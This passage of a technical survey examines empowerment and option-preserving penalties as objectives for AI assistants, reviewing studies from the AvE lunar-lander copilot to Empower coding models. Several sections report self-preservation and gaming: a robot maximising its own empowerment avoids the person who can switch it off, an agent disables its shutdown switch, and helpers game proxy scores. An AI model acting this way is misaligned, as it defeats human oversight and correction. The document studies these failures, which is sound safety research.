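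So far, the risk of death has been outside the person's control. If she can choose whether to die, death becomes one more outcome she can bring about, and her empowerment is log₂(k + 1). *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes an agent at the edge of a cliff. It prefers to have the option of jumping, but it won't jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. If its footing is unreliable, it will also move back from the edge to avoid falling by accident.

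This reasoning works for an agent that raises its own empowerment, because the same agent decides whether to jump. An assistant that raises another person's empowerment doesn't control that decision. The score for standing at the edge doesn't depend on how likely the person is to jump, so an assistant guided only by this score would prefer to leave the cliff unfenced even if the person is in despair.

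### Computing empowerment

In a deterministic world, a computer can simply list the reachable outcomes and count them. With noise it has to search for the best way of choosing actions. The standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, published in 1972. It gives every action sequence a the same starting probability p(a), and then repeats three steps:

1. Work out q(x), the overall probability of each outcome x when the agent chooses according to p(a).
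2. For each a, measure how much its outcomes differ from that average: D(a) = Σ p(x | a) ln [p(x | a) / q(x)].
3. Multiply each p(a) by e^D(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Each round shifts probability from actions that duplicate one another to actions with distinctive outcomes. The average of D(a), weighted by p(a) and converted to bits, is the current estimate of empowerment. The program stops when this estimate hardly changes between rounds.

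The agent with 100 actions is a convenient test of the algorithm. At the start each action has probability 0.01, so the common outcome has probability 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each of the 99 duplicate actions by 1/0.99 and the probability of the remaining action by 100. After rescaling, the remaining action has probability one half and the 99 duplicates share the other half, which gives the correct answer of one bit after a single round. Noisy channels usually take more rounds.

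The main obstacle to computing empowerment is the number of action sequences. An agent with five actions has 25 sequences over two steps, about 9.8 million over ten, and about 95 trillion over twenty. Each step in these grid worlds is a single move, so twenty steps would be only about enough for a person to cross a room.

The choice of horizon would remain unsettled even with a faster computer. Salge and colleagues observe that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny locked room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, provided the walls are at least a step away. Very long horizons can hide differences too. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do anything from anywhere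 has no reason to prefer one place to another.

The same thing could happen in Nadia's house. Over a week she can move the boxes away from the shed and visit her sister anyway, so blocking the door barely reduces her measured empowerment. An assistant using a long horizon therefore gives little weight to losses that people can reverse, while a short horizon leaves out harm that comes later.

Several approximations make empowerment practical to compute over longer horizons. *Impoverished empowerment* starts with action sequences a few steps long, keeps only those that contribute most, and extends them by a few more steps. Another method computes empowerment from a random sample of sequences, but Salge and Polani warn that this works well only in deterministic worlds with distinct states, and only if the outcomes don't spread out too much.

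Physical robots pose a further difficulty because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Without noise, an exact position could encode unlimited information and empowerment would be infinite. Designers therefore have to assume some noise or round positions to the nearest whole number, but rounding creates false differences between positions. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 units along a line. At position 1.5 it can end up in either of two rounded positions, while at 1.0 it always ends up in the same one. It therefore looks more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

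A much faster method treats the effect of actions as roughly linear, with noise that follows a bell curve. The calculation then splits into independent directions in which the agent can push the world. If the agent's pushes in one direction have 15 times the power of the noise, that direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. A procedure called *water-filling* divides the agent's limited effort among the directions to maximize the total number of bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method and has the designer choose which parts of the future state count.

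Other researchers use neural networks to estimate empowerment. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as "notoriously expensive to compute" and says true empowerment is often an ideal that people can only approximate. An assistant for real people would therefore maximise an estimate, and it could exploit any error in that estimate through proxy gaming.

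### Effective empowerment

*Effective empowerment* is the information that a person's actions carry about later states, given how that person actually behaves. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all possible ways of choosing actions, so effective empowerment can never exceed it, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. They also prove a bound that relates empowerment to goal power.

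Suppose Nadia goes to the office on 80% of days, to the library on 10% and to the market on 10%, and never visits her sister. If her plans always succeed, her effective empowerment is 0.92 bits, while her empowerment is 2 bits. When the robot blocks the shed, her empowerment falls, but her effective empowerment doesn't change. An assistant that protected only effective empowerment would have no reason to keep the shed clear, and Nadia couldn't get the bicycle when she finally wanted it.

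People who act predictably also score low on this measure. A doctor who goes to her clinic every morning because she loves the work has zero effective empowerment over where she spends the day. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly argues that once an artificial agent chooses actions to achieve an objective, it has fewer ways of acting and its empowerment shrinks. Someone who picked a destination by rolling a die would score much higher than the doctor, but it would be strange for an assistant to encourage that.

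Effective empowerment is, however, easier to estimate from records of behaviour and to use in training an assistant, because it depends on what people already do. Computing empowerment, by contrast, requires a model of what would happen if they did things they never do. Estimates from records can still mislead, because mutual information doesn't distinguish causation from correlation. If Nadia carries an umbrella on rainy days, there is mutual information between her umbrella and the wet streets, even though the umbrella doesn't make them wet. The estimate has to account for the rain that was already falling when she picked up the umbrella.

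*Active Inference* also distinguishes *objective empowerment*, the control an agent could have in principle, from *subjective empowerment*, the control it believes it has. If Nadia wrongly thinks the shed is blocked, her subjective empowerment is lower than her objective empowerment, and a helpful robot would tell her the door is clear. Raising subjective empowerment alone would be a poor goal, because the robot could do it by telling her about options that don't exist.

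### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani were among the first to propose that robots should protect human empowerment. Their proposal was inspired by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which say that a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless this would break the First Law, and must protect itself unless this would break either of the other two. Such laws are hard for robots to follow because words like "harm" are so ambiguous that even courts argue about what they mean. Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity, which the robot tries to raise through its own behaviour.

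| Quantity | Channel | Asimov's law | What it should secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | From the human's actions to the human's sensors | First | The human's safety and freedom to act |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the human's actions to the robot's sensors | Second | A robot that stays within reach and responds to the human |
| Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | Third | The robot's ability to keep working |

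In one simulation of human empowerment, a laser blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. When the person is near the beam, her empowerment is highest if the robot stands in front of the laser, since she can then walk past. Her empowerment is low if the robot stands right beside her, because it gets in her way. Nobody had to program a rule about lasers or personal space. However, when the robot is far from her, small changes in its position don't affect her empowerment, so it has no reason to come back.

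Transfer empowerment provides that reason, because a person has little influence over a robot that has wandered off. It also rewards a robot for responding to people consistently. The robot doesn't have to understand orders, since a person can learn that a certain gesture makes it move left and then use the gesture as a command. But as with the reversed switch, the score measures only consistency, so a robot that always went left when told to go right would score as well as one that obeyed.

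Robot empowerment is the most worrying of these quantities. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close. Its empowerment falls as it approaches her, so a robot that maximised only this quantity would avoid the person who can switch it off. Similarly, a computer-controlled companion in a video game avoided standing in front of the player because the player might shoot it. The designers reduced this behaviour by having the companion assume that the player meant well. A capable AI system might not assume this about people who were thinking of shutting it down.

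Transfer empowerment has the opposite effect, because it is high at the distance where the person can stop the robot. Salge and Polani note that control over something like the robot's position is limited, so one party can gain control only if the other loses it. A robot that uses both quantities therefore has to weigh its own control against the human's.

Salge and Polani consider ranking the quantities as Asimov ranked his laws. But a robot can nearly always find some action that raises human empowerment slightly, so under a strict ranking it would almost never act on the other two. Adding the quantities avoids this, but then somebody has to choose the weights. When the game's designers used a weighted sum, the companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then killed the enemies attacking them. Salge and Polani defend this choice, arguing that a player might well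 accept a small injury to keep a companion.

They also conjecture that human empowerment could be enough on its own, given a long enough horizon. A robot that expected people to need it later would stay in working order and respond to their instructions, because doing both would increase people's options. If this is right, the robot would value its own survival only as a means of helping people, which would be much safer than rewarding self-preservation directly.

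Salge and Polani give another reason why a long horizon is necessary. Laws often restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, as environmental laws do, and a robot with a short horizon would count the restrictions but not the damage. They therefore think human empowerment currently suits interactions with immediate consequences, such as keeping out of a person's way, and they don't offer it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. Their conjecture depends on horizons of months or years. Nobody can compute empowerment exactly over horizons that long, and, as in the maze, the score may no longer distinguish a good situation from a bad one.

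## Assistants trained to increase a person's influence

Nobody can compute a person's empowerment exactly outside small worlds, so researchers who train assistants to increase it use estimates that take less computation. Most use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a high numerical reward. The estimate is all or part of the reward, and the researchers don't tell the assistant what the person is trying to do.

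### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe what they believe to be the first successful use of the idea with real people. The title is short for Assistance via Empowerment, and the assistant's reward is

reward = general reward + c × the person's estimated empowerment

The general reward covers things that matter regardless of what the person wants, such as not crashing into anything. The constant c sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

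Suppose a person faces four closed doors, A to D, and wants to go through C. Door A is too small for her, and D leads to the same place as C. A robot that tries to infer her goal might wrongly guess B and open only that door. A robot that raises her empowerment opens B and C. It has no reason to open A or D as well, because neither would let her reach anywhere new.

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who heads straight for a goal cell whenever she can. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. It estimates her empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves, counting the different arrangements of person and blocks that result, and taking the logarithm of that count. Du and colleagues also tried an approximation that takes less computation, which simulates random moves and measures how widely the end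 points spread (their variance).

They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
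| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Raises the variance stand-in | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference works better than empowerment when the list of candidate goals is short and includes the right one. When the list was long or left out the right goal, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of her goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more from her and neither moved again. An empowerment assistant would have moved the block because it was in her way. A human helper would probably have guessed what she was waiting for, so an assistant with a better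 model of people might also have avoided the problem.

The person needed about two and a half times as many steps in the centre of the grid with the empowerment assistant as with an assistant that knew the goal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't outperform an assistant that knows the goal, and that empowerment isn't the best choice when an assistant can infer goals accurately. They suggest combining empowerment with goal inference.

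The variance stand-in is fast enough to use while a person plays a game, but it is only loosely related to empowerment. The locations of two shops at opposite ends of a city have a higher variance than those of ten shops on one street, although the ten shops offer more choice. Random disturbances also spread the end points without giving anyone more control. The stand-in therefore assumes that such disturbances are small and equally strong everywhere.

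### The lunar-lander study

Du and colleagues tested the stand-in with people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game is very hard for humans. A computer copilot shared the controls and could replace a player's input when it estimated that another action would do much better. At each moment, the copilot simulated ten random sequences of actions and added the variance of the lander's final positions to its reward.

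The copilot also earned a reward for successful landings, so it was already learning the task, although it couldn't see the landing site and relied on the player's last 20 inputs. The study therefore tests whether an empowerment bonus improves an assistant that has another reward, and doesn't show that the bonus would be enough on its own.

The bonus mostly helped simulated pilots. A pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time landed in 30.7% of games with the bonus and 8.5% without it. For a pilot that moved only sideways, the rates were 10.8% and 2.8%. The bonus made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (37.3% and 38.4%).

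Twenty people then each played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each copilot. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the order varied between players. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to steady the lander, although nobody had programmed it to. This makes sense because a player can steer a slow, upright lander almost anywhere, while a tumbling one will crash whatever the player does.

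The bonus, which was meant to increase players' control, clearly improved their performance, but the evidence that they felt more in control is weak. When asked whether they had enough control, players gave an average agreement of 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players also commented that the copilot made the lander steadier but gave them less control over the sideways thrusters.

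The result also depended on keeping the bonus small. Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and found that 0.001 worked best. A copilot that gave the bonus too much weight could prevent landing.

### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator that can predict what would happen if the person acted differently. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching. Their experiments use a *leader*, which is a program already trained to pursue some goal, and a helper that doesn't know the goal. The helper's reward is an estimate of how much choice the leader has, with later choice counting for less than present choice. They define choice in three ways:

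- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so it also takes account of how likely each state is.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's very next action.

If the world is deterministic and the leader sometimes tries each available action, the logarithm of discrete choice equals empowerment. The other two measures depend on how the leader behaves and can be misleading about influence. If Nadia's bus takes her to one of four stops at random, her entropic choice is two bits, even though she has no control over where she goes.

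Immediate choice is the easiest to compute, but it can be high just because the leader is undecided. A leader who is equally likely to make any of five moves has 2.32 bits of immediate choice. If she makes one move 90% of the time because she knows what she wants, and divides the rest equally among the other four, she has only 0.67 bits. A helper could therefore raise its reward by keeping her undecided.

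In a grid called the Door Scenario, the leader can reach an apple only while the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. In the Dead End Scenario, the door is always open, but the apple is at the end of a narrow passage. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. It stayed out of the way when it looked further ahead, presumably because the leader could walk in and out again within the period it considered.

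Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran AvE in both grids, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only with a horizon of 3 and left the passage clear only with a horizon of 1, so none of the three horizons worked in both grids. They suspect this is because AvE's estimate, as used in practice, mixes the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

Two larger games used immediate choice. In a foraging game where two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper learned to cooperate about as well as one that shared the leader's reward for apples. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the choice score gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes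 mainly when a pursuer catches it. If so, the helpers did better because the choice score is easier to learn from, and the result doesn't suggest that choice matters more to the leader than escaping.

In both games, the leader was a program, so the researchers could calculate the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy instead of estimating it from observations. Nobody can read a person's policy this way, so the experiments leave out one of the harder parts of helping people.

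### Learning influence from experience

Counting or sampling possible futures soon becomes impractical in larger worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which estimates effective empowerment, rather than empowerment itself, by training neural networks on records of a human and an assistant acting together.

The training works like a matching game. The program takes a moment from the records and has to pick out a state that really came later from a set that also includes states from other moments. It learns two ways of scoring how well a later state fits:

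1. One score uses the current state, the assistant's action and the human's action.
2. The other uses the current state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the human's action.

The assistant's reward is the first score minus the second. After enough training, this equals, up to a constant,

log [P(later state | current state, both actions) / P(later state | current state, assistant's action)]

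Suppose Nadia has a 25% chance of being at the library in an hour, but a 50% chance once we know that she turned left at her gate. If she does go to the library, the ratio of the second probability to the first is 2, and her turn carried one bit of information about where she would be. If all roads were closed except the one to the library, she would end up there whichever way she turned, so the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm zero. The assistant gets a higher reward when the human's actions affect what follows, and the average of this reward over many moments is the effective empowerment.

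The first tests used AvE's grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The next tests used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant worked from images of the kitchen, and its partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens. The reward-inference assistant tried to infer its partner's goal from the partner's behaviour.

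| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR beats the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. The random assistant also does at least as well as AvE in every kitchen and beats reward inference in two, so the competing methods were weak here. The table includes no assistant that knows how the game awards points, so it can't show how much of the possible help ESR provides. Among other things, ESR learned to follow its partner's lead by waiting for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

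### A theorem linking influence to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves that, under certain assumptions, a person with high effective empowerment must be getting a reasonable amount of what she wants. The result is

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is effective empowerment and e is about 2.718. J is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals she might have. β measures how strongly she favours better actions over worse ones. Rearranging gives a minimum for J of e√E / β. If β is 10 and E is 1 (measured with natural logarithms), her average reward is at least 0.27. If β is 20, the minimum falls to about 0.14, so the guarantee is weaker for people who choose well.

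The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. This is unrealistic in most worlds. For example, someone going to her sister's house cares whether she gets there but not how the leaves lie in the gutter on the way.

It also assumes that the horizon is very long and that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now. The second assumption excludes death and every other irreversible change, which are among the outcomes a safe assistant most needs to avoid.

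Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a minimum for a person's average reward. If her average reward is already 0.8, an assistant could raise the minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 while her actual average falls to 0.6. Because J is an average over possible goals, increasing J can also make things worse for someone with a particular goal.

ESR has to observe the human's actions, and because it learns by trial and error alongside her, she has to put up with its mistakes. None of the experiments included real people.

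### Language models that stop at decisions

The five researchers behind ESR later worked with Jens Tuyls to apply effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common complaint that a programmer accepts a large block of suggested code, then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong guess about what she wanted. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

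Their method, called Empower, needs only a collection of finished programs. It prepares each training example as follows:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each following *token* is, given everything before it. A token is a word or a piece of one.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
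4. Train the assistant to produce exactly the text up to that point and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60. The product is about 0.85 after four tokens and 0.51 after five, so the assistant learns to write the first four and leave the fifth to the programmer.

The assistant's training is connected to empowerment because predictable text carries little information. If everybody would write the same line next, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence over how the program turns out, so she loses little by letting the assistant write it. The training does not reward the assistant for empowerment or measure what the programmer can do afterwards.

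This reasoning works in only one direction, because the information a token carries about the finished program can't exceed the uncertainty about that token but can be much smaller. For example, a variable's name is hard to predict and usually makes no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant will stop there just as it would at a real design decision. It may also fail to stop at an important decision if most programmers make the same choice, even though a user who wants something unusual needs it to stop there.

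Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models as assistants on 4,138 programming-contest questions, each with a solution written by another language model. They tested the assistants on 554 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model played the human. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, wrote a few tokens of its own, and repeated this up to 50 times. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test, alongside the result for the best-performing alternative. The alternatives were the same models without this training, or trained on suggestions of fixed or random length.

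| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower scores highest in every row, although its lead in the fifth is about as large as the margin of error. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 192%, appears to compare Empower's 28.2% with the 9.7% that one of the trained alternatives achieved. The improvement over the same assistant without training, which scored 17.0%, is 66%.

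The comparison does not include the simulated programmer working alone, so the results show that Empower is a better assistant than the others, but not how much any of the assistants helped. Some may have made the programmer perform worse.

### The study with programmers

Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people to each work on one of two short Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

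Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If people had no preference, 14 or more would choose it only about 1.5% of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant, and later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.91 for the other assistant.

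More than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant were wrong or unwanted. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, so people accepted fewer from Empower, roughly 17 compared with 21. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long. Participants may simply have preferred an assistant that interrupted less, and the study didn't include an equally brief assistant that was brief for some other reason.

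The simulated tests also used a much higher threshold, about 80%, whereas a pilot study with people supported a setting equivalent to about 6%. At the lower threshold, the assistant can keep writing long after its continuation has stopped being obvious.

The reported results cover what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not how many solved the problem. Preference is a doubtful measure of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, points out that most data on human preferences reflect short-term wants, and that training on such data may not serve people's long-term interests. After fifteen minutes with an assistant, a programmer can tell whether it is pleasant to use, but not whether relying on it for a year will leave her able to do more or less for herself.

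### From small tasks to strong optimisers

These experiments show that in small tasks that last minutes, an assistant can help a person without being told her goal. But the tasks suit the method. In the obstacle grid, the person is trying to reach one cell, and the assistant's score goes up when she can reach more cells, so the score is close to what she needs.

Increasing a person's influence can also fail to help her achieve her goals in other settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with goal power and a related measure in randomly generated worlds that last a single step. The measures tended to rise and fall together, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time. The researchers also show that an assistant maximising empowerment can give a person broad influence over things that don't matter to any of her possible goals, even when it could instead have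 let her achieve every one of them.

Choosing which things count matters more in larger worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to raise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game with tools, resources and enemies. They estimated empowerment from how many distinguishable skills an agent can carry out from a given state. The agents learned to gather resources, make tools and build houses at night when enemies appeared.

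This is evidence that estimates of empowerment can now guide behaviour in fairly complex settings. But the researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory. If they had also counted health and hunger, an agent could have scored well by learning to control them precisely, including by making itself less healthy. An assistant that raised a person's empowerment would need a similar list of what to count, covering her whole life, and a mistake in the list could harm her.

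The designers also used their own knowledge of the goal to tune assistants that didn't know it. Du and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by counting successful landings, and Franzmeyer and colleagues could tell which horizon worked because they knew where the apple was. A company whose assistant helps people over several years can't check the assistant's settings this way, because the company doesn't know those people's goals, which may not have formed yet.

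The experiments provide even less evidence about safety under strong optimisation. In the lunar-lander study, the empowerment bonus worked as a small addition to a reward for landing. The coding assistant never maximised empowerment, and the other assistants had only a few moves available in a simple game. None of these assistants could deceive a person, change what she wanted, or stop her from switching it off, so the experiments could not show whether maximising her empowerment would lead an assistant to do so.

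## Rules that keep human options open

The assistants described so far earned a reward for giving people more influence. An AI system could instead do an ordinary task and avoid destroying the options people already have.

If Nadia's robot had to maximise her options, it would never finish. After clearing the shed door, it could buy her a second bicycle, then raise money for a car, and it would have a reason to seek control of the resources it needed. If it only had to avoid destroying her options, it would keep the boxes away from the shed and carry on tidying. It would have no reason to acquire anything, and it could comply fully by doing nothing.

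However, the second robot offers nothing to somebody who already has few options. If Nadia used a wheelchair and lived up a flight of stairs, a robot that never built her a ramp would not take away any of her options.

### Option value

The case for keeping options open rests on *option value*, the extra value a choice has because it lets people decide again later, when they know more.

Suppose the robot could throw away a box of Nadia's old papers to free a shelf. The space is worth 10 to her, but there is a 10% chance that she will need the papers, which would then be worth 60. Compared with keeping the papers for ever, throwing them away now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 on average. Now suppose that in a month she will know whether she needs them, and that freeing the shelf a month later is worth 9 to her instead of 10. If the robot waits, there is a 90% chance that it can throw the papers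 away and she gains 9. Otherwise it keeps them and she gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on average, about twice as much as acting now.

This advantage depends on her learning something. If she will know no more in a month than she does today, waiting only keeps her from using the shelf. It also depends on the loss being permanent. If she could print new copies for almost nothing, the robot might as well clear the shelf today.

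Bostrom applies this reasoning to humanity. As *Unpicking Extinction* explains, he argues that people have not yet settled what they want, individually or as a species, so they should put off irreversible changes until they are wiser. The post questions how much this adds to the case for preventing extinction. It also points out that waiting isn't always the cautious choice, because avoiding some dangers may require drastic new technology.

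Chakrabarti (2025) addresses the argument to AI systems in an open letter asking them to spare humanity. A system that expects to learn much more may later discover reasons to value life on Earth, and destroying the biosphere and then restoring it might take more resources than preserving it. But this argument is about the value of the AI's own options, so it leaves out what people would lose by being killed. A system that could recreate humans with few resources would lose very little option value by killing everyone.

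### Relative reachability

A robot needs a way to weigh lost options against its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that banning every irreversible change would be too strict, because nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead:

total reward = task reward − β × d

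Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a *baseline*, the course of events that designers use for comparison, and β sets how heavily the agent is penalized for that distance. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase instead of knocking it over to save a few seconds, but it still breaks eggs when its task requires it.

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The trouble is that an agent that can't get back pays the full penalty whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by checking every state separately. If R(x; y) is 1 when the agent can certainly get from state x to state y, and 0 when it can't, then

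d = (1/N) × Σ max[R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0]

where N is the number of states and the sum runs over every state s.

Suppose a small world has ten states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. It then takes an action that makes five of them unreachable. Each of the five contributes 1 to the sum and the others contribute 0, so d = 5/10 = 0.5. If β is 10 and the penalty applies once, the agent will take this action only for a task reward of more than 5.

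A refined version also counts delays by multiplying R by a number such as 0.99 for each step needed to reach a state. A state that was one step away and is now eleven steps away contributes 0.99 − 0.99¹¹, or about 0.09, roughly a tenth of a total loss.

Gains never make up for losses in this formula. If the agent could have reached five of the ten states but can now reach only the other five, the penalty is 0.5, even though the agent still has log₂ 5 bits of empowerment. A robot that swapped Nadia's piano for a drum kit would therefore be penalized for the loss of the piano, even if she could do as many things as before.

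Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in a grid where a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box aside and can still move it afterwards. Neither push can be reversed exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore received the maximum penalty under the simple measure, and the agent took the short route, whereas with relative reachability it took the longer one.

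### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a list of extra goals in place of a list of states. The agent isn't pursuing these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward it could expect on extra goal i if it took action a now and then did its best on that goal. Then

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

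score(a) = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where "nothing" means doing nothing for one step and λ sets the price. The division stops the result from depending on the scale of the extra goals' rewards.

For example, suppose an agent could get 10, 6 and 4 on three extra goals if it did nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 if it took a shortcut. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, a fifth of the do-nothing total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value in most of the experiments, taking the shortcut lowers the agent's reward by about 0.13.

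This method, *attainable utility preservation*, is meant for designers who may have given the agent the wrong task. They can correct the task later, but that won't help if the agent has already destroyed something the right task requires. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. Turner and colleagues therefore hoped that preserving the agent's ability to achieve almost any set of goals would also preserve its ability to achieve the right one. In their grid worlds, doing this for five randomly generated goals was enough to prevent the side effects they tested for.

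It is less clear that random goals would work in a house, where most of them would concern things like the pattern of dust on a shelf. For more complicated settings, Turner and colleagues suggest using a few goals related to the agent's work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method and also measures an action's impact by comparing it with a designated baseline action.

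The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters when people try to switch the agent off. An agent can achieve nothing once it is off, so if doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch counts as a gain in ability. Turner and colleagues found that an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while one penalized for any change left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same difference when their baseline was an agent that never acted, but they warn that penalizing gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

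### How the baseline changes the verdict

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in two small worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, the agent's task is to walk to a goal square while the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. In the other, the agent's task is to rescue a vase before it falls off the end of the belt and breaks. The table shows the results for the version of relative reachability that counts delays.

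| Baseline | The present is compared with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Agent takes the sushi off the belt | Agent rescues the vase |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves the diner alone | Agent rescues the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Agent leaves the diner alone | Agent rescues the vase |

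With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized when the diner eats the sushi, because eating it can't be undone. The same baseline would give Nadia's robot a reason to hide her bicycle if she decided to sell it. Protecting people's options in this way would stop them from making any choice that rules out another.

The inaction baseline fixes this but causes the strange behaviour with the vase. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Once the agent has earned its reward, it puts the vase back to avoid further penalties.

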